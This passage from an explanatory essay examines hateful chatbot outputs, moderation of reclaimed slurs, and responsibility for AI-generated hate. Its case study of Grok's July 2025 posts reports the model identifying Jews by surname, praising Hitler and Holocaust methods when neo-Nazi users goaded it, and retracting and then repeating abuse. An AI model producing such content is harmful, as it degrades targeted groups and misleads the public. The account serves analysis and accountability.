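The half hour also has to be a difference that the output made. If a man would have found the same demeaning joke on a website two minutes later, the chatbot's version adds little or nothing to the harm he does. The average also has to stay roughly the same as the numbers grow, but a person's tenth insult may hurt less than the first because she has stopped taking the chatbot seriously, or more because she can no longer blame a glitch. It is also not obvious that benefits to other users should be subtracted from the total. Seglow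 would presumably say that 10,000 insulted people are still injured even if the chatbot talks 10,000 other people out of their prejudices.

The sum is much harder to interpret for changes in attitude. If each stereotyped story moved its reader a hundredth of a point towards prejudice on a 100-point scale, a billion stories would produce ten million points. Turning 100,000 perfectly tolerant people into complete bigots would produce the same total, but the two outcomes aren't equivalent. The points matter only if they have consequences, such as more landlords turning applicants away. They might wear off by the next morning or build up in the same reader over years of bedtime stories.

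Multiplying an estimated effect by a billion also multiplies its error. If the best estimate of a story's effect on prejudice is zero, give or take a tenth of a point, the total could be anywhere from a hundred million points less prejudice to a hundred million points more. An experiment with a few hundred people can rule out a large effect, but it can't tell a tiny harmful effect from a tiny beneficial one. Anyone who argues that a tiny harm must be serious at this scale first needs evidence that the harm exists.

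Damage to public assurance doesn't add up in this way, because a few dozen posts seen by millions of people could do serious damage while a billion private jokes might do none. Simpson borrows a better model from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's discussion of tax evasion. One evader doesn't noticeably harm anyone, but evasion weakens institutions that everyone depends on, so the state can reasonably prohibit each act. Hateful posts may wear down assurance in the same way. How much each one contributes will depend on how many others there are, so an estimate from a very hostile website wouldn't apply to a friendly one. Fumagalli accepts that hateful speech contributes to a hateful environment, but he thinks it is difficult to say how much, and the multiplication can't be done without that figure.

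## Whether it matters which group is targeted and who is asking

Some groups encounter far more contempt than others, so the same sentence may do more damage to one group than to another. Writers on hate speech disagree about whether a definition should reflect this. The American legal scholar Mari Matsuda thinks it should. She would permit hateful attacks on members of a dominant group when they come from people that group has victimised. Such attacks may hurt, but she thinks the hurt doesn't call for a legal response because the speakers have so much less power. Gelber (2019), in *Differentiating hate speech*, reserves the term for speech harmful enough to justify regulation. How harmful speech is depends on the speaker's capacity to harm and the target's vulnerability. For her, the targets of hate speech belong to groups that society already marginalises.

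Other definitions apply equally to every group. Susan Brison's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists traits such as race and sex without singling out particular races or sexes, so vilifying white people or men could qualify as hate speech. Most hate speech laws take the same approach.

Brown argues in *The “Who?” Question in the Hate Speech Debate* that whom a law should protect depends partly on why the law exists. If its purpose is to show the targets of hatred that they are valued members of society, leaving a group out could suggest that its members matter less. If its purpose is to preserve what Jeremy Waldron calls the assurance of equal standing, a group whose rights are secure needs less protection, because it would lose little of that assurance to a hateful leaflet. Developers face a similar choice. A company that wants to show every customer equal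 respect has a reason to refuse all contemptuous requests alike, while one that wants to prevent as much harm as possible has a reason to be stricter about some groups.

### Hateful counterspeech

The philosopher Maxime Lepoutre takes a position between these two. His main example is Louis Farrakhan, the leader of the Nation of Islam, whose sermons in the 1980s described white people as devils and snakes. Lepoutre calls this hateful counterspeech, meaning contemptuous speech by members of an oppressed group about the group that oppresses them.

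People who think counterspeech does no serious harm usually argue that the speakers lack authority. But a poor white bigot on a train may also have little authority, and most people who write about hate speech think he can seriously harm the person he shouts at. Lepoutre considers three explanations of how the bigot could do this harm, and asks whether they also apply to Farrakhan.

A man whom most people despise can still have authority among his followers, as Farrakhan did in an organisation of about 50,000 people. Ishani Maitra suggests that a speaker can also gain authority when other people stay silent. Their silence could equally give authority to a Black passenger who calls a white woman a devil.

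Only the remaining explanation supports treating the two cases differently. A slur against Black people gets much of its force from a history of oppression, and it may hurt more each time someone hears it. Slurs against white people have no comparable history and are much rarer. Lepoutre found that notable slurs against white people appeared 30 to 100 times less often than the n-word in Google's index of English texts from 1960 to 2019.

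Lepoutre thinks this history explains psychological injury better than it explains violence. A beating is a serious harm whoever suffers it, and describing any group as dangerous animals can encourage people to beat its members. He concludes that a law against speech that causes many kinds of harm should protect everyone. A law that dealt only with systemic discrimination, however, could reasonably protect only vulnerable groups.

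### A joke about one group but not another

A chatbot might write a joke about men who can't do housework but refuse to write one about women who can't drive. Lepoutre's argument about vilification doesn't settle this case, because neither joke comes close to vilification. The joke about men isn't counterspeech either, since a chatbot doesn't belong to an oppressed group. Any relevant difference between the jokes has to come from their targets. A woman who has heard jokes about women drivers all her life may reasonably be tired of them, whether they come from a colleague or from software.

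Treating groups unequally is therefore easiest to defend when the harm depends on history and repetition. It is very hard to defend for text that describes people as vermin or encourages attacks on them. A model should refuse to write such text about anyone.

Deciding which groups are vulnerable is also difficult for a product used worldwide. Hindus are a minority in Bangladesh and the majority in India, and the same chatbot may serve both countries. Lepoutre leaves one insult for poor white people out of his count because it concerns class as well as race. *Conceptual frontiers in the understanding of hate speech* discusses a homophobic slur against a straight man, where it isn't obvious who the victim is. Lepoutre also notes Brown's worry that openly unequal laws could provoke a backlash against the people they protect. A chatbot's double standard is particularly easy to expose, since anyone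 can type both requests and post the results.

If the reason for moderating slurs is the harm they do, whether to treat groups alike is largely an empirical question. Henry, Butler and Brandt (2014) consider whether a group's status explains why slurs against white Americans cause much less public controversy than slurs against Black Americans. Offence isn't the same as harm, but differences in offence make it less plausible that all slurs are equally harmful.

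Attitude-based accounts mostly treat groups alike. By DiFranco and Morgan's standard, contempt for all white people is as defective as contempt for all Black people. Someone may have good reason to be angry at an oppressor, but that reason doesn't extend to strangers of the same race. A user who requests a joke because he despises the people in it acts wrongly whichever group he chooses.

Meaning-based accounts usually distinguish between groups, because an act's public meaning depends on history. When the speaker is human, Deborah Hellman's condition that the speaker have power over the target is often another reason to treat groups differently. A Black tenant who insults his white landlord, for example, has little power over him. But a large developer has about as much power over its white users as over its Black users, so if its product demeans only one of these groups, the difference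 must come from what the outputs mean.

### Requests for reclaimed slurs

Who is asking matters most when the request involves a reclaimed slur, because the usual excuse for using one is that the speaker belongs to the group it targets. A chatbot doesn't belong to the group, and it usually can't check whether the user does.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, use the philosopher Robin Jeshion's distinction between two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, a word such as "queer" becomes an acceptable name for the group. In insular reclamation, members use a slur among themselves to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group. A chatbot can reasonably use "queer" in its own replies, as a newspaper can, but it shouldn't greet a user with an insular slur. Using the slur in a poem for the user to read to friends is different,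 because the user will be saying the word.

One argument for trusting a user's stated purpose is that lying about it often gains him little. Someone who pretends to be gay to get an affectionate poem containing a slur gets only the poem, since he already knew the slur. The model can also check whether the request fits the purpose without knowing who the user is. If he says the text is for a Pride party but asks for 200 insults about a named colleague, there is good reason to doubt him. Trust is riskier when the stated purpose would justify thoroughly hateful text, because someone who falsely claims to be testing a filter, for example, gets the text he wanted.

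Trying to verify identity would cause its own problems. Chance and colleagues oppose using software to predict who belongs to a group because it would support surveillance. Models may also use information about identity badly. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had four models classify 3,000 sentences as hateful or not, then repeated the test after either stating the speaker's ethnicity or rewriting the sentence in a dialect. For GPT-4 Turbo, stating the ethnicity changed about 2% of the verdicts and using a dialect changed 8% to 11%. The models were more likely to change a verdict from not hateful to hateful when the markers were African American or Jamaican than when they indicated one of the other groups tested.

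These models are now old. Not every changed verdict was a mistake, because the small model that wrote the dialect versions sometimes altered the meaning. In one example, a sentence about shooting children became a British complaint about young people who deserved a "bashing".

A developer could avoid these judgements by refusing all requests for slurs, a simple rule that treats every user alike. The rule also addresses the risk that a poem will circulate without its author's name, leaving readers unable to tell that a member of the group requested it. But it especially burdens people who have reclaimed the word, whom it is presumably meant to protect. A less restrictive option is to write the poem and leave a gap for the user to fill in.

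### Words whose meaning people dispute

Another option is to let the community concerned decide. In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger gives a reason to defer to people about what others call them, but sets aside how members use slurs among themselves. An elderly neighbour might recommend hiring Asian workers because of their work ethic, but refer to them by outdated terms that many people consider slurs. She might insist that she means no harm and that these are just the names of the groups. Bolinger thinks it is hard to show that she has misunderstood the words, because their meanings vary between communities of speakers and may be neutral in hers.

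Even so, she has good reason to stop using them. Bolinger compares her to a botanist who takes peanut brownies to his daughter's daycare and says they contain no nuts. He is right by the botanical definition, but he should expect people to misunderstand him, and a child with an allergy could die. The neighbour should likewise expect people to hear contempt in her words. The preferences of the people she describes are especially important, because disregarding what they want to be called is itself a sign of contempt.

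This argument also applies to language models, because it depends on how people will understand the words and not on what the speaker intends. It is more demanding for a chatbot than for the neighbour, because she may talk mostly to people her own age, while a chatbot has users of all ages in many countries. For example, a common English name for the Roma is a slur in Europe, but its status is less clear in the United States. A model can't avoid every word that offends someone somewhere, but it can use the terms its likely readers prefer and switch if a reader objects.

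### Disagreement within communities

Members of a community often disagree about the slurs used against them. Chance and colleagues selected 100 social media posts for each of three slurs, which target women, Black people and gay men. They recruited 21 participants through networks for Black people, queer people and women in AI, and six to nine members of the targeted community labeled each set of posts. Among other questions, participants answered whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, supposing first that the post's author belonged to the group and then that the author didn't. Seven participants also gave interviews.

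The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. An alpha of 0.8 is generally considered high, but no question in this study scored above 0.33. Participants agreed most about whether a slur was derogatory. When they supposed that the post's author belonged to the group, alpha for whether to report the post was only 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the slur.

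Chance and colleagues also compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, an older moderation tool that rates how likely a post is to attack people for their identity. They measured how far the tool was from the participants' views by taking the difference between its score for each post and the proportion of participants who would report that post, then averaging these differences.

| Slur against | Agreement on whether it was derogatory | Agreement on whether it was reclaimed | Gap from the tool if the author is a member | Gap from the tool if the author is an outsider |
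|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Gay men | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Black people | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The tool's scores for posts with the racial slur were much closer to what participants wanted for outsiders than for Black authors. It scored every one of these posts at least 0.40. This supports complaints from Black users that moderation suppresses their ordinary conversation.

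The interviews help explain the disagreement. One trans participant didn't reclaim the homophobic slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans. Sometimes people understood a post differently. Two people disagreed about a joke mentioning lemonade because only one of them took it as a reference to Beyoncé.

The participants were few and came from networks of people who work on AI, so the study can't show what Black people, queer people or women in general think. It does show that members of the same group can disagree about the slurs used against them. The participants saw isolated posts with no information about the author. They might agree more about requests to a chatbot, because a user can explain, for example, who a poem is for.

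Chance and colleagues discuss letting users choose their own moderation settings, so that a community wouldn't have to reach a single verdict. On a social network, a setting that hides a slur could also hide friendly conversation among Black users. User-chosen settings would work better in a private chat, where one person's choice doesn't change what anyone else sees.

### How models judge reclaimed slurs

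*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same 300 posts to test whether automated systems could distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. It tested four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems designed for moderation (Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API for comparison. The majority view of the community participants was treated as the correct answer, and by that standard about 59% of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way.

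None of the systems agreed reliably with the participants. Their agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 means chance. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful, although its designers built it to recognise harmful requests to chatbots, not to judge social media posts.

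The systems did worst on the racial slur, where the highest agreement score was 0.04. Chance and Chang point out that this burdens Black users in particular. But the participants' agreement with one another about whether that slur was reclaimed was −0.03, so the systems had barely any shared judgement to match. That low agreement doesn't justify WildGuard's results, which would have conflicted with the judgement of any participant who thought even one of the posts was reclaimed.

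Adding definitions to the prompt improved the results for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made them worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. The longer prompt also added an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the participants had done when deciding whether a slur was reclaimed. Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction rather than from the definitions.

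For ShieldGemma, the researchers instead added a sentence stating that reclaimed language didn't violate the policy. The model's average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang treat this as a general drop that didn't help the system tell them apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that the added sentence helped a little, but at the risk of missing more real abuse.

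The models' explanations gave little sign of deeper understanding. Once given the definitions, the models repeated words such as "pride" and "camaraderie" for all three slurs and left out some of the more specific descriptions they had given before. These models are now old, so newer ones may do better, but they still won't have information about who wrote an unsigned post.

Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the speaker's identity doesn't matter and sending other cases to human reviewers. They also recommend involving communities in writing the policy. Human review is more practical for public posts than for chatbots, whose users expect an answer within seconds and may not want a stranger to read the conversation.

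### Who decides what is insensitive

Communities can also help identify demeaning text that contains no slur. For *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) worked with two minorities in Bangladesh: Hindus and the Chakma, a mostly Buddhist Indigenous people. Over a month, 11 members of each group shared posts they found insensitive and explained why. The researchers collected 53 examples concerning Hindus and 79 concerning the Chakma. In one example, a Muslim user mocked people guarding Hindu temples and offered to help if anyone wanted the idols broken.

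The researchers then built a system that looked up relevant examples and explanations and gave them to GPT-4 along with the post it was judging. One post was by a member of the Bengali majority. It told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't realise how little they knew. GPT-4 alone did not flag the post as insensitive. With the community's explanations, it labelled the post dismissive, and an expert on Indigenous rights thought that answer was more accurate. For another post, both versions flagged an offensive term for Indigenous people but missed an obscenity about Indigenous women.

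The system's main advantage is that people can inspect and revise the explanations it uses without retraining the model. But Das and colleagues tested it on posts from the same collection, so it could look up what the community had said about the post it was judging. The results don't show how well it would handle new posts.

They also asked 15 people from majority and minority groups which of five feedback styles, such as a teacher's, a mediator's or a judge's, was most useful. Preferences varied with ethnicity (p = 0.0104), but the researchers found no evidence that they varied with religion (p = 0.596). With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference by religion. It also compared styles, so it doesn't show whether people preferred feedback that drew on the community's explanations.

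Even a carefully collected set of explanations can favour some members of a community over others. Most of the Hindu participants came from disadvantaged castes, which Das and colleagues saw as a useful corrective to upper-caste interpretations of Hinduism. Their Hindu expert said that some schools of Hinduism reject idol worship, but he still thought it insensitive for an outsider to tell Hindus to give it up. The researchers acknowledge that their system could reduce minorities to a fixed set of views, and they want communities to be able to challenge and revise its contents.

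## Who is responsible for a hateful output

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies on X. xAI had trained the model and written its instructions. X, which xAI owned, published the replies automatically, and users had asked the questions, some of which were innocent. No person wrote the worst sentences, so the case is a good test of how responsibility divides among developer, deployer and user.

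### The posts of July 2025

Accounts of that week give conflicting dates, mainly because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice. On Friday 4 July, Elon Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". On Sunday 6 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added a line about not avoiding politically incorrect claims to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each request. Many commentators blamed this line for what followed, but xAI blamed a second update, which went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July.

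Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the apology xAI posted overnight between 11 and 12 July. In it, xAI said that the update had unexpectedly revived some outdated instructions, and that staff had tested them and identified three as the cause of Grok's behavior. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to match the mood of a thread, including any hate already in it. The update was live for 16 hours.

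The posts appeared on Tuesday 8 July. CBS News reports that Grok wrongly identified a woman in a screenshot, accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods, and hinted that her Jewish-sounding surname explained it. Users asked what the hint meant, and Grok replied with a stereotype about Jews. One user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok named Hitler. When another asked why, Grok approvingly described the methods of the Holocaust, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Neo-Nazi accounts joined in and prompted it to go further. In a letter to Musk, American legislators complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025).

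xAI deleted posts, suspended Grok's public replies and later removed the outdated instructions. It also took the "politically incorrect" line out of the prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use. But Grok 4, which it launched the next day, had a similar permission, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* points out. A week later xAI had to change the prompt again. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found the name "MechaHitler", which Grok had given itself on 8 July.

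xAI's explanation is probably incomplete. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) notes that Grok had repeated a trope about Jews running Hollywood on 5 July, before either change. The independent researcher Simon Willison, in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a change of prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI had also trained Grok with weaker safeguards than its competitors used. This matters for dividing responsibility, because writing the system prompt is usually the deployer's job and training is the developer's. Often they are different companies, and each can blame the other. Here xAI did both.

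### Wanting it, foreseeing it and profiting from it

The users bear very different amounts of responsibility. Someone who asked what the remark about the surname meant only wanted an explanation, while the neo-Nazi accounts wanted the posts and got them. Musk partly blamed users when he wrote afterwards that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget notes that some of the replies contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. The provocateurs' guilt also doesn't reduce the company's, because the company provided a system that produced hateful posts on request.

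xAI intended something too, though probably not this. The New York Times tested Grok's answers to political questions and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of them to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. So the company was deliberately steering the model's politics. Wanting answers that lean right is a long way from wanting praise of Hitler, and the company took the posts down. Intending a hateful output isn't always a fault either. Engineers who generate hateful sentences to test a filter intend every one of them.

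The case against xAI rests more on what it could have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted the exact sentences, but chatbots had produced similar ones before. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than a day after launch, because Twitter users had baited it into praising Hitler. In May 2025 Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in reply to a question about a baseball player's pay. xAI blamed the "white genocide" reply on an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. So by July the company knew that a few words in the prompt could change what Grok told the public.

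Carelessness means failing to take the precautions that a foreseeable risk calls for, and there is good evidence of it. After the May incident, xAI began publishing its system prompts so that outsiders could check them, but Willison found that the first of the instructions xAI blamed in July had never appeared in the published versions. The company was also slow to act. It says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at 3 p.m., so if xAI meant morning in California, Grok went on posting for at least three hours after staff knew.

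The legislators call xAI reckless in their letter, which is a more serious charge and harder to show, because a reckless person sees the risk and goes ahead anyway. If the second update revived the old instructions by accident, nobody weighed the risk of reviving them. The line added on 6 July was deliberate, but it was not obvious that permitting well-substantiated claims would lead the model to praise Hitler.

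Profit affects how much a company should spend on precautions, though it doesn't make the company the author of an output. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX, which by then owned Grok, told prospective investors in May 2026 that some of Grok's modes were designed to be more irreverent. Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now* reports that the same filing warned that such features could produce content people might view as abusive or discriminatory. Companies routinely list risks in these filings, so the warning isn't an admission of fault. But a company that sells an irreverent mode, and knows what content it can produce, can reasonably be expected to pay for safeguards.

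By March 2026 users had found that they could ask Grok for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) describes public replies containing racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Another post mocked the victims of the Hillsborough football disaster, and when people complained, Grok replied that a user had requested it, LBC reports. The users wanted these posts, which makes them more culpable than most of the people who questioned Grok in July. But their requests are a weak excuse for the company, which by then had eight months' warning of what Grok could post in public.

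The private joke differs from these cases because only the person who wanted it received it. He is responsible for wanting it. The developer could foresee such requests, but it delivered the joke only to the person who asked. If he then posts the joke, he becomes its publisher. X, however, designed its service so that asking Grok a question also published the answer. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately when xAI froze the public account, so the company could evidently separate the two.

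The user of a story generator that keeps writing helpless heroines is hardly responsible for the pattern, since she didn't ask for it and probably can't see it. The developer is much better placed to look for it.

### Löhr's responsibility gap

The philosopher Guido Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that for much of what chatbots produce, nobody is responsible in the way a speaker normally would be. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible but no one qualifies, usually because no one controlled or could have foreseen the outcome. The idea comes from a 2004 paper by Matthias, who imagined an elevator that learns from traffic in the building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

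Löhr thinks speech creates a special kind of gap, because the obligations that come with it run from one person to another. A drunk driver answers to the whole community, but a man who promises to mow his neighbour's lawn owes it to that neighbour. Similarly, someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays owes it to that friend to be right. Chatbots constantly produce what look like promises and assertions, and users expect the usual commitments to come with them, but a chatbot doesn't seem capable of owing anyone anything.

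One solution is to treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for the company. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he also imagines a future Alexa that needs about a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and remind the owner that the device is still learning. They can't say why it failed this time, so Löhr concludes that the company isn't answerable for the failure.

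This leads Löhr to a dilemma. If nobody can take on the commitments, then perhaps chatbots don't really speak, and we have no words for what they do. Otherwise we have to broaden our idea of responsibility so that it applies to the chatbot itself. He finds the second option more attractive.

The first option is less alarming than he suggests. People describe a satnav as telling them to turn left without thinking that it owes them anything. A lecture called *Responsibility gaps meet Wittgenstein* proposes that a model's output counts as speech in one "language-game", roughly a practice with its own way of using words, but not in another, and that neither is more correct. That seems a sensible description of how people talk, but it lets companies choose whichever game suits them. xAI had instructed Grok to reply just like a human, and after the outcry Grok's replies described the posts as the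 result of a bug.

Hateful outputs fit Löhr's argument poorly, and he partly concedes this. He expects companies to take responsibility for racist or sexist outputs because they can fix the problem. Insults also differ from promises. A promise creates a new obligation to a particular listener, so it matters a great deal who made it. The duty not to degrade people exists before anyone speaks, and it protects people who have never used the chatbot. A Jewish reader who came across Grok's posts had a complaint against the company that instructed the model and published its replies, whether or not anyone had, strictly speaking, spoken to her.

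Something like Löhr's gap does appear with apologies. CBS News reports that Grok's replies several times acknowledged misidentifying the woman in the screenshot, then went back to making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. If a person did this, we would say the apology was insincere or that he had gone back on it. Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can only imitate apologies. If they are right, neither description fits Grok. xAI's apology also came from Grok's account, but according to Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, it appeared to be an official company statement and not generated text.

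A company can also take on the commitment in advance. A shop that honours a misprinted price commits itself to a number that nobody meant to print. xAI could likewise undertake to remove and apologise for any hateful post by Grok, without endorsing the post. In Löhr's example, Amazon avoids answering for the cold dinner largely because its manual told customers to expect mistakes, but Amazon wrote the manual and could have written a different one. It would be strange if companies could create responsibility gaps just by printing disclaimers.

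This reply depends on a company being willing to make the commitment, and someone who reads the output of a freely downloaded model running on a stranger's computer may not find one. A company also can't do everything a speaker can. A person who insults someone can explain why they think so, and can change their mind. xAI can explain how the sentence came about, but there may be no opinion behind it for anyone to defend or give up.

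### Howard's two duties

Political philosophers have worked out a fuller account of what social media companies owe people when users post hateful things. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, bases these obligations on two ordinary duties. One is the duty to defend people from harm when the burden is reasonable, as when a passer-by sees someone drowning in a pond. A platform that learns of a dangerous post can easily remove it, and therefore should. But this duty doesn't require a platform to search for such posts, just as it doesn't require the passer-by to hire lifeguards.

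The other duty is to avoid complicity in other people's wrongs. Howard argues that someone can be complicit just by providing a space where people will foreseeably do wrong, without taking reasonable steps to prevent it. For example, a parking garage company that won't install proper lighting can be complicit in muggings there, even if the owner doesn't want them to happen. But not everyone who contributes to a wrong is complicit. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to a nightclub couldn't have known that the passenger would kill someone there. Platforms can foresee hateful posts, so they have to search for them as well as respond to complaints. If their algorithms also spread the posts to more people, they contribute more to the wrong and must do more to prevent it.

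Howard writes about platforms that host what their users write. A company whose own product generates the text seems to be in a worse position, but not all of his premises apply to it.

A company whose model produces hateful outputs has a duty to defend people from them, and that duty is stricter because the company created the danger. Howard points out that someone who carelessly sends a boulder rolling towards you has a much stronger duty to save you than a bystander has. On 8 July, xAI announced that "since being made aware of the content" it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posted. This wording resembles a bystander's account of discovering a danger, but xAI had created this one and could have checked Grok's posts before publication from the start.

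Complicity applies only partly here, because it requires someone else to commit the main wrong. The neo-Nazis who goaded Grok did so, but when Grok insulted Jews without prompting, there was no other wrongdoer, unless the model itself can be one. Even then, the company has a simpler duty not to harm people itself. Howard discusses a similar case in which an algorithm gathers and spreads posts that would be harmless on their own. If the platform could have known this would happen but the users couldn't, he thinks the platform is the only wrongdoer.

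Howard's limit on what companies must do also needs adjusting for language models. A parking garage could guarantee that no crime happened there only by closing, and the public would lose its parking. Similarly, Howard would tolerate some wrongful posts because social media gives people valuable opportunities to express themselves and organise. Developers can make a comparable argument, since a model that could never produce a contemptuous sentence would probably be useless to a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue. But an unprompted insult from Grok did not express anyone's views or help anyone organise. The only reason to tolerate such outputs is that eliminating them may be impossible or may ruin the product for other uses.

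The private joke mostly falls outside this account. Howard is concerned with speech that is wrongfully harmful or dangerous, and sets aside speech that might be wrong without being either. If the joke doesn't make the man any likelier to mistreat people, the developer has no one to defend and no harm to be complicit in. The developer could still have its model refuse to write the joke, but would need a different reason.

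### The same rules for people and machines

Hateful outputs often reach the public because a person copies them into a post. In *Moderating Synthetic Content*, Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue that platforms should judge such posts by the same rules as any others. One of their examples is a post claiming that geologists recommend eating a small rock every day. Someone could invent this as a joke or copy it from a language model. Readers who don't know where the post came from will react the same way in either case, so it would be arbitrary to remove one post and leave the other.

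Special rules for synthetic content also tend to leave gaps. Meta's former policy on manipulated media applied only to videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said. It wouldn't have covered an AI-generated image, posted during the conflict in Gaza, of explosions in the shape of a Star of David destroying a city. A general rule against hate speech can cover that image without requiring platforms to determine whether it's synthetic, which they can't do reliably.

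Fisher and colleagues accept that it can matter when readers know a machine produced something. A fake recording of a politician may become harmless satire once it is labelled as AI-generated. But a label doesn't neutralise a degrading picture of an ethnic group, because the person sharing it may still be attacking that group. That person may instead be drawing attention to a model's biases, and platforms already make a similar distinction when people repost hate speech written by humans.

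A common justification for removing hateful posts doesn't apply when a bot posts them, as Grok did. On this view, which Fisher and colleagues take seriously, a platform should respect its users' free expression, but removing a user's hateful post doesn't violate her rights because she had a duty not to post it. A bot has no such duty, just as a shark or a hurricane has none, and it has no right to speak either. It therefore isn't obvious why a rule against hateful posts should apply to bots.

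Fisher and colleagues reply that the people who build bots and run their accounts do have duties, and that removing a bot's post can enforce those duties. They add that because no speaker's rights are at stake, a platform only has to weigh the audience's interest in seeing the post against the harm it does, which makes removing hateful posts by bots easier to justify.

This is a good reply, but it gives up some of the neutrality they set out to defend. If removing bots' posts is easier to justify, there will be borderline posts that a platform should leave up when a person writes them and take down when a bot does. For example, a woman who has left a strict religious community may have a strong interest in posting a bitter attack on its beliefs, while Grok has no comparable interest in posting the same words. So the rules can be neutral about which tools a person used, but perhaps not about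 whether the poster is a person.

Stricter treatment of bots would also have drawbacks. Fisher and colleagues say that a bot can't engage in counter-speech (speech that answers or condemns hate), so its hateful content has negligible value for an audience. That may be true of a bot that posts abuse at random. But if a user comes across an antisemitic meme and asks Grok to explain it, she needs a reply that describes the meme, and that reply is useful to her regardless of any intent behind it.

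None of this would have exempted the posts of 8 July, since any plausible rule against hate speech would cover praise for Hitler as the man to deal with Jews. The difficulty was enforcement. Fisher and colleagues rely on platforms to hold the owners of bot accounts to the rules, but xAI owned both the account and the platform.

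## Free expression and the case against restriction

The easiest way for a company to avoid hateful outputs is to have its model refuse more requests, but each refusal leaves someone without a text they wanted. Critics of cautious chatbots see this as a loss of free expression, though it is less clear whose expression is lost. In a transcript from the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), the moderator of a panel on AI and free speech recalls that his wife texted back "But it's not people?" when he mentioned the topic to her.

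### Whose freedom is at stake

In *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, a July 2026 essay for the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, the philosopher Étienne Brown imagines two laws. One would ban the sale of chatbots that fail safety tests, for example by generating dangerous conspiracy theories. The other would ban chatbots unless their developers can show that the chatbots are politically balanced. Both laws would limit what chatbots can output without stopping any person from saying anything.

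The model is the weakest candidate for a right to free expression. Étienne Brown cites John Basl and Joseph Bowen, who argue that only something with well-being can have moral rights, and only something conscious can have well-being. Theories of consciousness conflict on whether AI is conscious, and probably will continue to, so Brown leaves the question open. Even if models had rights, this might not help the case against restriction. If a model that had learned to decline racist requests had a right to express itself, the right would presumably cover its refusals, and a user who tricked it into writing a racist joke would be overriding that right.

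The company has a stronger claim to free expression. The US Supreme Court has said that social media companies make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show, and Étienne Brown thinks training a model is at least as expressive. He also gives a reason for doubt, which is that expressive conduct has to convey a message its audience would recognise, and few people would see a ban on spam as a message. But even if the company is expressing itself, its freedom covers refusing outputs as well as permitting them, just as a newspaper uses its freedom of speech when it rejects a racist letter. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, a 2024 report that criticises chatbots as too restrictive, accepts that companies have this freedom. The company's freedom is a reason for governments not to dictate outputs, but it doesn't give anyone grounds to complain that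 a developer is too cautious.

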